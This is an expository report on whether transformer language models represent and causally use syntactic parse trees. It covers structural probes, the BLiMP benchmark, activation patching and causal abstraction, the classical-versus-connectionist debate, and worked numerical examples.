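# Syntactic tree structure in transformers and whether the models use it

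## Parse trees, transformers and the question of use

A parse tree is a diagram that shows which words in a sentence form a phrase, which phrases sit inside others, and which nouns go with which verbs. Linguists draw these trees by hand, and parsing programs usually learn to draw them from large collections of hand-drawn examples. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from plain text without any trees. Since 2019, however, researchers have recovered parse trees from these models' internal activations, at first with a very simple tool called the structural probe.

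Researchers can recover syntactic trees from a transformer, but it is less clear whether the model uses those trees to predict words or whether they are only a by-product. This question has a longer history in the dispute between classical and connectionist accounts of the mind. With transformers, experiments can address it, because researchers can change something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

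### Constituency and dependency trees

A constituency tree groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. With parentheses around each phrase, the tree for "The keys to the cabinet rust" is ((The keys (to (the cabinet))) (rust)). The noun phrase "the cabinet" is inside the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which is inside a larger noun phrase, "The keys to the cabinet", the subject of the sentence. Substitution is a rough test of the grouping. For example, "they" can replace the whole subject ("They rust"). The words "the cabinet rust" are also adjacent, but they don't form a phrase in this sentence.

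A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and has no separate nodes for phrases. "Keys" depends on the verb "rust", as its subject. "Cabinet" depends on "keys", and the small words depend on the nouns they belong to. The tree still preserves much of the phrase structure, because a word and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, usually form a phrase. For example, "keys" and the words below it in the tree form "The keys to the cabinet".

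The number of links on the path between two words is their tree distance. For the verb of the example it looks like this:

| Word | Places from "rust" in the sentence | Links from "rust" in the dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| The | 5 | 2 |
| keys | 4 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 3 |
| cabinet | 1 | 2 |

The tree distances depend slightly on the annotation scheme. Here "to" attaches to "cabinet", which puts "cabinet" two links from the verb. Schemes that make the preposition the head of its phrase put it three links away. Under either scheme, "keys" is the closest word to the verb in the tree, although "cabinet" is closest in word order.

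In English, a plural subject takes "rust" and a singular one takes "rusts", so a speaker who matched the verb to the neighbouring noun would say "The keys to the cabinet rusts" instead of "The keys to the cabinet rust". Linguists call a noun in the position of "cabinet" an attractor when its number differs from the subject's. Researchers often use sentences of this kind because a rule based on word order gives a different verb form from a rule based on tree structure.

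### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, for simplicity, one token per word). It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write what a standard layer does to each vector as a sum:

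vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to a word's vector, so the vector at any depth equals the initial word vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, and most searches for syntax start there.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another, so at least one head has to carry the plural of "keys" if it is to affect the verb. A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the query vector at one position with the key vectors at the positions it can attend to, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions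 in these vectors, and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the query's position. Each layer contains many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the design reserves none of them for grammar.

In next-word training, which produced GPT-2, the model reads from left to right and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Such models are causal, meaning that no position has access to later ones. In the example, a causal model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", so any information it uses about "keys", the noun the verb must agree with, has to reach that position first. In masked-word training, which produced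 BERT, the model fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Such models are bidirectional.

Neither training task gives the model a parse tree. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, note that neural language models can train without any labelled data. The training signal concerns only which token stood where. A large web corpus will contain some textbook parses as ordinary text, but its sentences are not paired with their own parses. The tasks still reward telling the subject from the attractor, because a model that can do so will predict "rust" more accurately, and a parse would be one way to tell them apart.

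### Reading, removing and replacing

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from another model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes the original model, which stays unchanged, from the vectors it produces at a given layer and the probe that maps those vectors to labels such as parts of speech or tree distances. The labels come from a second, human-annotated dataset, so trees enter the experiment through the probe's dataset. The probe's score depends on the probe and this dataset as well as on the model under study.

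Ablation means removing a component or a direction from the activations to see what the model loses. If the model gets worse at agreement, the removed part contributed to agreement, provided that the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

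Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from a run on a different input. A researcher might run a causal model on "The keys to the cabinet" and measure how strongly it favours "rust" over "rusts", then run it on "The key to the cabinet" to get replacement vectors. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces one vector, such as the one at "cabinet" in a middle layer, with its counterpart from the second run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of that vector is the measure before the swap minus the measure after it. A large drop would mean that information about the subject's number has reached this position by this layer and that later layers use it.

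All of this needs some behaviour to measure, and minimal pairs provide it. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, usually one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This requires no trained classifier, so whatever the score measures was already in the model.

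Warstadt and colleagues checked each set of pairs with twenty crowd workers. The majority vote matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases, and individual workers matched it in 88.6%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of short strings, scored 61.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The gap between the two models is wider on subject-verb agreement, where the 5-gram model scored 60.3%, GPT-2 89.0% and individual people 90.9%. In the running example, "keys" is just inside the four-word window, but in "The keys to the old cabinet" it falls outside.

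The templates sometimes yield sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the results often have implausible meanings and little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues are less worried about the implausibility, since both sentences in a pair are equally odd and the difference in probability is still due to the grammar. That reply does not address the lack of variety. If most sentences in a set share one structure, a model can do well on the set with a rule that works only for that structure.

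### Three claims that often run together

Statements such as "the model knows syntax" tend to combine three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

One claim is that a tree is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. In the example, a probe that has never seen the sentence would place "keys" one link from "rust" and "cabinet" two links from it. A probe that succeeds is direct evidence for this claim, but one that fails is only weak evidence against it, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

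A stronger claim is that the model uses what the probe decodes. In this report, a structure is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the output in the way its content predicts. If someone edited the activations so that "cabinet" became the subject in the decoded tree, a model that relies on the tree should move from "rust" towards "rusts". Probing alone cannot establish this. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its score doesn't take the model's original task into account. He describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they altered the training data so that a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the resulting model.

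There is little disagreement on the principle that finding a property in a model does not show that the model uses it. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, distinguish correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal ones, which test how the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and would use ordinary probing only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

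The remaining claim is that the model uses constituent structure, not something simpler that tends to accompany it. An intervention can succeed without settling this. If a patch at "cabinet" turns "rust" into "rusts", the model may have parsed the sentence, or it may have kept a "plural verb due" mark that it set at the first noun. The rule "agree with the first noun" gives the right verb for "The keys to the cabinet rust" and needs no phrases. It fails on "Near the cabinets the key to the drawers rusts", where the first noun and the nearest noun are both plural and only the structure identifies "key" as the subject. Unless the test includes sentences like the second one, both accounts fit the data.

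Correlated features can also mislead a probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on synthetic text in which the activations did not contain the probed concept. When the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. The probe's accuracy rose as the concept and the task became more correlated, because the probe was detecting the feature for the main task. Real sentences contain many such correlations. For example, neighbouring words are often neighbours in the parse tree too.

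### The state of the evidence

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, the broadest systematic review of this research, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) cover 337 articles, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025. They screened 636 candidates, excluded studies of other architectures and studies without experiments, and recorded 3,074 individual results. They conclude overall that transformer language models encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge.

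Broad evidence indicates that syntactic information can be decoded from transformers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, most often with the best results in the middle layers. Of 140 papers that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Both figures rely on self-reported results, and Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences favour positive findings. The count also uses "mechanistic" loosely, including papers that inspect components without changing them.

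On BLiMP the models in the review average 72%. This average pools models of very different sizes and amounts of training data, and it is only about eleven points above the 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues, so it is a poor measure of what a good transformer can do. The best model equals or exceeds human accuracy in seven of the eleven categories compared. The median score is above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% where grammar depends heavily on meaning, as with quantifiers or the reference of "himself". Probes, however, succeed at much the same rate whichever phenomenon they target. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as a further sign that successful probing does not measure whether a model uses syntactic structure.

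There is much less evidence about whether models use syntactic structure. Of the studies in the review, 81% are purely observational and only 19% intervene on the model. The research is also narrow, with 69% of the articles testing only English. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%, although BERT predicts masked words and today's chat assistants descend from models that predict the next word. Only 13% of the studies compare the two types. In the BLiMP results that the review collected, bidirectional models such as BERT lead at smaller sizes, but every model with more than a billion parameters is a next-word model, so whether that lead holds at larger sizes is untested.

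## What would count as using constituent structure

An intervention can settle whether a model uses a parse tree only if it is clear beforehand which result would count as use. Cognitive scientists argued about this in the late 1980s, over neural networks far smaller than a transformer. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units, while their classical opponents held that thinking requires symbols built out of other symbols. Much of the debate was about human minds, but part of it was about the difference between structure that an observer can extract from a network and structure that has effects inside it.

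### Constituents as real parts

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) defines a classical system by two claims. First, its complex representations have parts, and what a whole represents depends on what the parts represent and how they are arranged. Second, its processes apply to representations because of that arrangement. The paper's example is a machine that writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule "whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P". From "A&B" it writes "A". If P is itself a long expression, the machine writes all of it, because the rule concerns only the outermost structure. "A" is literally part of "A&B", so whenever "A&B" is on the tape, "A" is too.

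They compare this machine with a small network in which activity in a node standing for A&B excites a node standing for A. The network draws the same inference, but the A&B node does not contain the A node, and only its label has parts. A researcher could relabel every node without changing how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does.

A tree that a probe recovers from a transformer is, at first, a label that a researcher attaches to the activations. The model may run the same way whether or not the label fits. Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the physical properties that encode the structure also cause the behaviour. By their definition, a system that contains structured expressions but operates without regard to their structure is not classical. This is close to the distinction between structure that can be decoded from a model and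 structure that the model causally uses.

The two claims are meant to explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity, the fact that having some mental abilities goes with having certain others. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If a thought consists of words in the slots of a pattern, both thoughts can be built from the same words and the same pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without constituents does not explain systematicity, and that a network with them merely implements a classical system, much as a chip implements a program.

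Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replies that their argument would rule out structure in every network. They start with networks that have one node per concept, then assert that nothing changes when a pattern over many nodes replaces the single node. Yet both sides agree that a network can implement a Turing machine, the idealised computer on which classical theories draw. Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed set of nodes. Such a network can represent a combination only by switching on the nodes for its members, so it represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" identically. Patterns spread over shared nodes avoid this limit because the pattern for a word can vary with the word's place in the structure.

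### Tensor products, with numbers

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives an exact method for representing symbolic structures with vectors. It treats a structure as a set of roles, such as subject, and a set of fillers, the items that occupy the roles. Every role and every filler is a vector. Multiplying each number in a filler by each number in its role gives the tensor product of the two, which binds the filler to the role. The sum of these products represents the whole structure.

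We can represent each noun in "The keys to the cabinet" as a pair of numbers, ignoring the small words. The first number marks singular (1) or plural (2) and the second identifies the noun, so "keys" is (2, 3) and "cabinet" is (1, 4). We also give each role a pair of numbers. The subject role is (0.6, 0.8), and the modifier role, for the noun inside "to the cabinet", is (0.8, −0.6).

| Step | Result |
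|---|---|
| Bind "keys" to the subject role | (1.2, 1.6, 1.8, 2.4) |
| Bind "cabinet" to the modifier role | (0.8, −0.6, 3.2, −2.4) |
| Add the two | (2, 1, 5, 0) |

To recover the subject, split the sum into the pairs (2, 1) and (5, 0) and take the dot product of each with the subject role:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

The result is (2, 3), the vector for "keys". The same steps with the modifier role give (1, 4), the vector for "cabinet". Swapping the two nouns, as in "The cabinet for the keys", changes the sum to (2.2, −0.4, 4.8, 1.4), so the representation distinguishes the two arrangements. Adding the noun vectors without roles would give (3, 7) in both cases.

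Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length one. A third role vector in two dimensions could not be independent of these two, so adding a third noun would mix part of it into what is recovered for the others. Smolensky shows that extraction is completely accurate until the structure exceeds the network's capacity, after which accuracy declines gradually. The four numbers for "The keys to the cabinet" can also fill a role in a larger structure. Binding them to another two-number role gives eight numbers, and repeating this step builds trees.

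Smolensky wanted many soft constraints to act at once on the individual numbers in these vectors, rather than have the network run a classical program on them. Operations on symbols would then describe the outcome only approximately. A transformer that worked this way might follow the tree in most sentences and deviate from it in some, so a few deviations would not prove that it has no tree.

### Whether an absent part can be a cause

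The vector (2, 1, 5, 0) does not contain the vector for "keys" the way the written phrase contains the written word. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin centred their objection to Smolensky on this difference. As Chalmers reports the argument, a process can be sensitive to structure only if instances of the parts are present whenever the whole is. A part that exists only in an observer's calculations cannot affect the process. Fodor and McLaughlin saw a dilemma for connectionists. If mental processes do not respond to constituents, systematicity remains unexplained, and if they do, the network is at best an implementation of a classical system.

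*Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996), a defence of Smolensky, takes up a related objection, that a vector has no unique decomposition. In the example above, the vector (2, 1, 5, 0) breaks down just as exactly into the fillers (2, 5) and (1, 0) if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those fillers are not nouns. Guarini answers that a written sentence has the same problem, since a reader could cut the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system cuts at the spaces because it is built that way, and a network unbinds with particular role vectors for the same kind of reason. The decomposition is therefore a fact about the system that processes the vector, and an observer has to discover it rather than choose it.

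In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, Van Gelder questions the premise that a whole must contain its parts. He distinguishes the classical style of compositionality, which he calls concatenative, from a connectionist style, which he calls functional. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a sentence contains words. Functional compositionality requires general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back. Tensor products meet this weaker condition, so a representation can be compositional without being classical. But functional compositionality only requires that the parts be recoverable, and a structure can be recoverable without any later process using it.

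Chalmers took on that remaining problem with an experiment first published in 1990. He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices for each of subject, verb and object gave 125 sentences of each type. One network learned to compress the tree for each of these 250 sentences into 13 numbers and to expand the numbers back into the tree. Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive. For all 50 active sentences held back from training, the output decoded to the correct passive. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, also generalised perfectly.

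The network never received the words separately during the transformation, and Chalmers calls the operation "direct and holistic". He concedes that merely extracting the parts would be a weak reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, since a system that always unpacks its representations before working on them is essentially classical. His evidence that this network works differently is its design and output, which don't show whether its hidden units compute something equivalent to unpacking. The test was also narrow, because all the sentences had one of two shapes and the compression network had trained on all 250 of them, including the 50 later used for testing. Since training covered 75 of the 125 combinations, the transformation network had very probably been trained on every word in every position. The result shows generalization to new combinations of familiar words, but not to new words or constructions.

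Even so, the strong form of the objection fails, as the small example shows. Suppose a later component multiplies the four numbers by the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and adds the results. The total is 2, the plural mark of "keys", which the component could use to select "rust". If "key", with the vector (1, 3), replaces "keys", the four numbers become (1.4, 0.2, 5, 0) and the total is 1. Changing the modifier from "cabinet" to "cabinets" leaves the total the same. The component responds only to the subject's number, so the subject can be causally relevant even though no part of the vector is a separate copy of it.

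Chalmers and Guarini both quote a further argument from Fodor and McLaughlin. Fodor and McLaughlin granted that someone could wire a network so that it represents "a loves b" only if it can represent "b loves a". But they argued that someone could equally wire a network that pairs "a loves b" with an unrelated thought, so the architecture does not explain why systematicity is a law of human minds. Chalmers answers that a brain wired differently might also lack systematicity, and that the relevant question is which networks would develop under normal conditions. Guarini answers that tensor product networks, unlike networks in general, guarantee systematicity once they have the vectors for the words and roles.

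The philosophical dispute remained open. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails but argues that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. McLaughlin was still replying to Smolensky in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997), seven years after his paper with Fodor. Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for transformers, because a model uses constituent structure whether it implements a classical parser or processes its trees in some non-classical way.

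### A tree recovered by a linear map

A linear map, which only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, can recover a filler from a tensor product. A structural probe also applies a linear map to a model's vectors, so the example can show what a successful linear probe leaves undecided.

If the component above instead had weights (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), it would output 1, the singular mark of "cabinet", and select "rusts". Changing "keys" to "key" would not affect its output. A probe could still recover the subject from the same four numbers with complete accuracy, and it would get the same score in both networks because it reads the vector before either component acts on it. Telling the networks apart requires changing the subject's contribution to the vector and observing the verb.

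An intervention would still not show that the role (0.6, 0.8) means "subject", because a network that bound the first noun to this role in every sentence would have the same numbers here and would respond to the same edits. Only sentences whose first noun is not the subject could show whether the role means "subject" or "first noun".

Smolensky also chose the roles in his networks, whereas any roles in a trained transformer would have been learned. A researcher who trains a probe on annotated trees picks one decomposition in advance. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), a critical review of research on syntax in language models, describes an experiment by Kulmizev and colleagues that probed the same models for two kinds of dependency tree. In one kind, content words are the heads of phrases, and in the other, function words such as prepositions are. The probe recovered both kinds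 about equally well on some annotated datasets and clearly favoured one on others. The preference depended partly on the probe, the annotation and the shape of the trees. A high score for one kind of tree is therefore weak evidence that it is the kind the model represents.

### Criteria for language models

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two conditions correspond closely to the information being decodable and being causally used.

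The least familiar condition is misrepresentation. If activations represent which noun is the subject, they should sometimes be able to represent the wrong noun, and the model should then act as if that noun were the subject. Suppose a model prefers "The keys to the cabinet rusts". If the tree decoded from that run has "cabinet" as the subject, and correcting the activations restores "rust", then the tree accounts for the model's error as well as its successes. Without the second result, the wrong tree might be the probe's mistake rather than the model's. If the decoded tree is correct but the verb is still wrong, either the verb did not depend on the tree or something went wrong at a later step.

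Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a more exact standard for use. A researcher writes down a hypothesis as a small causal model. In a model of agreement, the parse might determine the subject, the subject determine a number, and the number determine the verb form. The researcher then matches each intermediate variable with part of the network's activations, replaces the "subject" activations with those from a run on another sentence, and makes the same replacement in the causal model. If the hypothesis is right, the network and the causal model should now give the same verb form.

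The small model is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under all such replacements. In practice, researchers report how often the two agree. This test is much stricter than an ablation, because each replacement has to produce the particular output that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers have begun to run such tests on the vectors that represent grammatical roles in recent language models.

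Agreement between the two can still be misleading. Searching for activations that match a variable is a form of training, so the match should hold on sentences not used in the search. Those sentences also have to include cases where the hypothesis and simpler rules predict different verbs.

### Different tests, different questions

Some apparent contradictions in this research arise because the experiments tested different things. Kulmizev and Nivre sort the experiments into three kinds. Targeted evaluation measures behaviour, using minimal pairs like those of BLiMP. Probing examines internal representations. The third kind measures performance on language-understanding tasks after a researcher has scrambled the input or given the model extra syntactic training.

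They also separate syntactic structure from what they call coding properties, the visible signs that partly express the structure. In the English sentence "the dog chased the cat", word order shows who chased whom. In Finnish, case endings do, and the words can come in almost any order. Agreement is one of several coding properties, so a model can master English agreement without having learned English syntax in general. Ignoring word order on some task also doesn't show that a model lacks syntax.

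This makes the scrambling experiments harder to interpret. Kulmizev and Nivre report that BERT kept 70% to 90% of its performance on a standard set of understanding tasks when researchers shuffled, sorted, duplicated or dropped the words of the test sentences. One group of researchers concluded from results like this that models do not yet know syntax, and another that the tasks do not require it, but we cannot tell from the scores alone which group is right.

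Kulmizev and Nivre ask three questions about any combination of model, task, training data and aspect of syntax: does the model learn that aspect, can it learn it, and does it need to? One sound positive result shows that a model can learn something, but no number of failures shows that it cannot. An early study of recurrent networks, an older design, found little evidence that they learned agreement from plain text, and a later study found that they could. It is harder to show whether a model needs syntax. Extra training in parsing brought BERT and its relative RoBERTa almost no benefit on understanding tasks. To conclude that the tasks do not need syntax, a researcher would also have to show that the model had learned syntax and that this knowledge affected its behaviour on the tasks. Whether a model uses its syntax is therefore a separate question, and researchers have to answer it before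 they can say whether the model needs syntax.

Average scores can also hide whether a model uses structure in particular constructions. Kulmizev and Nivre cite work in which ordinary parsers with respectable overall scores were almost always wrong on certain long-distance constructions. A transformer might likewise use structure for agreement across a short modifier and rely on something simpler elsewhere. Results could also vary with the words being combined. Martin and Doumas argue that tensor products make a role's representation depend on its filler, so that "fuzzy" is not the same in "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin", whereas people treat it as the same. Their argument is about theories of human thought, but if a transformer's roles varied in this way, an edit that worked for one noun could fail for another.

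A positive verdict on a given model therefore has to pass four tests, all on that same model:

1. The tree is recoverable. A probe finds it in the activations for sentences that were not in the probe's training data.
2. A simpler variable does not explain the result. Word order, the identity of the words and marks such as "plural verb due" predict something different from the tree on at least some of the test sentences, and the model follows the tree.
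3. Editing the tree changes behaviour as the tree predicts. When the edit makes "cabinet" the subject, the model moves from "rust" towards "rusts", and predictions that do not depend on the subject stay roughly where they were.
4. The effect holds across words and constructions. An edit found with one set of nouns and one type of sentence also works with unfamiliar nouns, with other kinds of modifier, and in sentences where the subject does not come first.

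## Training a structural probe to recover a parse tree

Researchers have to find a parse tree inside a model before they can edit it. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Hewitt and Manning claim that a single linear map, the same for every sentence, turns the distances between word vectors into distances in the parse tree.

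### From activations to a tree

The procedure starts with a treebank, a collection of sentences with human-annotated parses. Hewitt and Manning used Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees in the Stanford Dependencies format. They ran each sentence through a model and kept the vectors from one layer. When the model split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

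Let h_i be the vector for word i. The probe is a matrix B, and its prediction for the tree distance between two words is

predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The double bars stand for length. The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares every number in the result and adds the squares.

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances, while the language model stays unchanged. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

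loss = (1/n²) × Σ |tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j, in both orders. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 1.3 between "rust" and "keys", 0.9 between "keys" and "cabinet", and 1.8 between "rust" and "cabinet". The true distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the errors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. If these three words were the whole sentence, the loss would be 2 × 0.6 / 9, or about 0.13.

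The predicted parse is the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. In the example, this adds "keys"–"cabinet" at 0.9 and "rust"–"keys" at 1.3, which connects all three words and gives the correct tree even though none of the predicted distances is exact.

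The undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true dependency links that appear in the recovered tree. "The keys to the cabinet rust" has five links. A chain that joins each word to the next contains two of them, "The"–"keys" and "the"–"cabinet", so it scores 40%. Hewitt and Manning also report how accurately the predicted distances rank all pairs of words, including those far apart in the tree.

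A spanning tree has no root, so it does not show which word in a link depends on the other. To recover this direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with its own matrix, in which ‖Bh_i‖² approximates the depth of word i, the number of links between it and the root of the parse tree. In the example, "rust" has depth 0, "keys" 1 and "cabinet" 2. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and in each link the deeper word is the dependent.

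### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning found that fitting the squared distance worked better than fitting the distance itself, but they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied a geometric one. Give every link in the tree its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at zero, and place each remaining word at the sum of the link vectors on its path from the root. Four words of the example need three dimensions:

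| Word | Links on the path from the root | Position |
|---|---|---|
| rust | none | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | rust–keys | (1, 0, 0) |
| cabinet | rust–keys, keys–cabinet | (1, 1, 0) |
| The | rust–keys, keys–The | (1, 0, 1) |

The squared distance between "rust" and "keys" is 1² = 1, and between "rust" and "cabinet" it is 1² + 1² = 2. "The" and "cabinet" differ by 1 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is also 2. These squared distances match the number of links between the words in the tree. In general, a path of m links is m perpendicular steps of length one, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. This works for any tree, and a tree of n words needs at most n − 1 dimensions. Each word's squared distance from the origin is also its depth in the tree, so the same arrangement would satisfy both of Hewitt and Manning's probes.

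Plain distance cannot match the tree for the same four words. "Rust" and "cabinet" would have to be 2 apart and each 1 from "keys", which is only possible if the three lie on a straight line with "keys" in the middle. For the same reason, "rust" and "The" would have to lie on a straight line with "keys" in the middle. "The" and "cabinet" would then occupy the same point, although the tree puts them two links apart. This problem arises wherever a word has three or more links.

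Coenen and colleagues add that the link vectors can be random. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could approximate the arrangement by placing each word a random step away from its head. BERT matches this geometry only roughly. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT represents something quantitative that dependency grammar lacks. How far apart the two words in each relation typically are in the sentence might also explain part of the variation.

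### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, an older recurrent network, and two sizes of BERT. They compared these models with baselines that contain information useful to a parser but should not be able to parse.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
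| The same vectors, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative comparison, because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. BERT-large scores about 23 points higher. Hewitt and Manning conclude that the probe cannot simply learn to parse from any informative set of vectors. The scores in the root column need more caution, because a probe on vectors without context already identifies the root more than half the time. Main verbs are usually the root, and the word alone is often enough to tell that it is a verb.

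The probe scores 82.5%, so it gets more than one link in six wrong. Hewitt and Manning say that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better, but they were not trying to build the best parser. Such a network could compute much of the tree itself, so its success would be weaker evidence of how the model arranges the information.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanied the paper, applies the probe to agreement. It shows BERT-large's trees for four sentences, each with more plural nouns than the last between a singular subject and its verb. Some links are plainly wrong, such as one between "the" and a verb, but the subject is close to the verb in every tree. This was also true when the verb was wrongly plural, so the probe was probably not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. The article presents these trees as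 illustrations and leaves a systematic study to later work. The verb was also part of BERT's input, whereas a causal model has to predict it.

### Rank, layer and the form of the map

The number of rows in B sets the number of dimensions in the transformed vectors and limits B's rank. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a square B has about a million adjustable entries, while one with 64 rows has about 65,000. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128 rows. A smaller matrix can fit fewer chance patterns in the treebank, and its success suggests that the tree information occupies a small part of the activations. This is plausible because an exact tree for a 30-word sentence needs only 29 dimensions.

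Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores. The best results for BERT come from the middle of the network or a little above it. Early layers have had little chance to combine information from different words, and the last layers have to produce token predictions. A peak in the score shows where a linear map recovers the tree most accurately, but the model might use the information at another layer.

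Some alternatives keep the map linear but make it easier to inspect. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) use the fact that any matrix can be written as a rotation, a scaling of each dimension and another rotation. The last rotation does not change lengths, so the probe can drop it. The remaining rotation and scaling factors can describe exactly the same distances as B. A factor near zero means that its dimension contributes almost nothing.

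On BERT-large, this orthogonal probe ranked tree distances about as accurately as the ordinary one, with correlations of 0.842 and 0.843. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained both probes on randomly generated trees, which a probe can only memorise. The orthogonal probe memorised less, with a slightly lower correlation for random distances (0.220 against 0.242) and a larger gap for random depths (0.136 against 0.206). This modest advantage must come from training, since the two probes can express the same distances.

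The scaling factors also show how many dimensions the probe uses. It used 189 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to predict distance and 137 to predict depth. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty that pushed more factors to zero, a single dimension still gave a correlation of 0.822 with depth, whereas the correlation for distance fell to 0.746 with 14 dimensions. Depth therefore looks more like a property of individual words than like a tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained one rotation for several tasks together. None of the dimensions used for syntactic distance were used for word meaning (how closely two nouns or two verbs are related in a dictionary hierarchy), but some were also used to predict how far apart two words were in the sentence.

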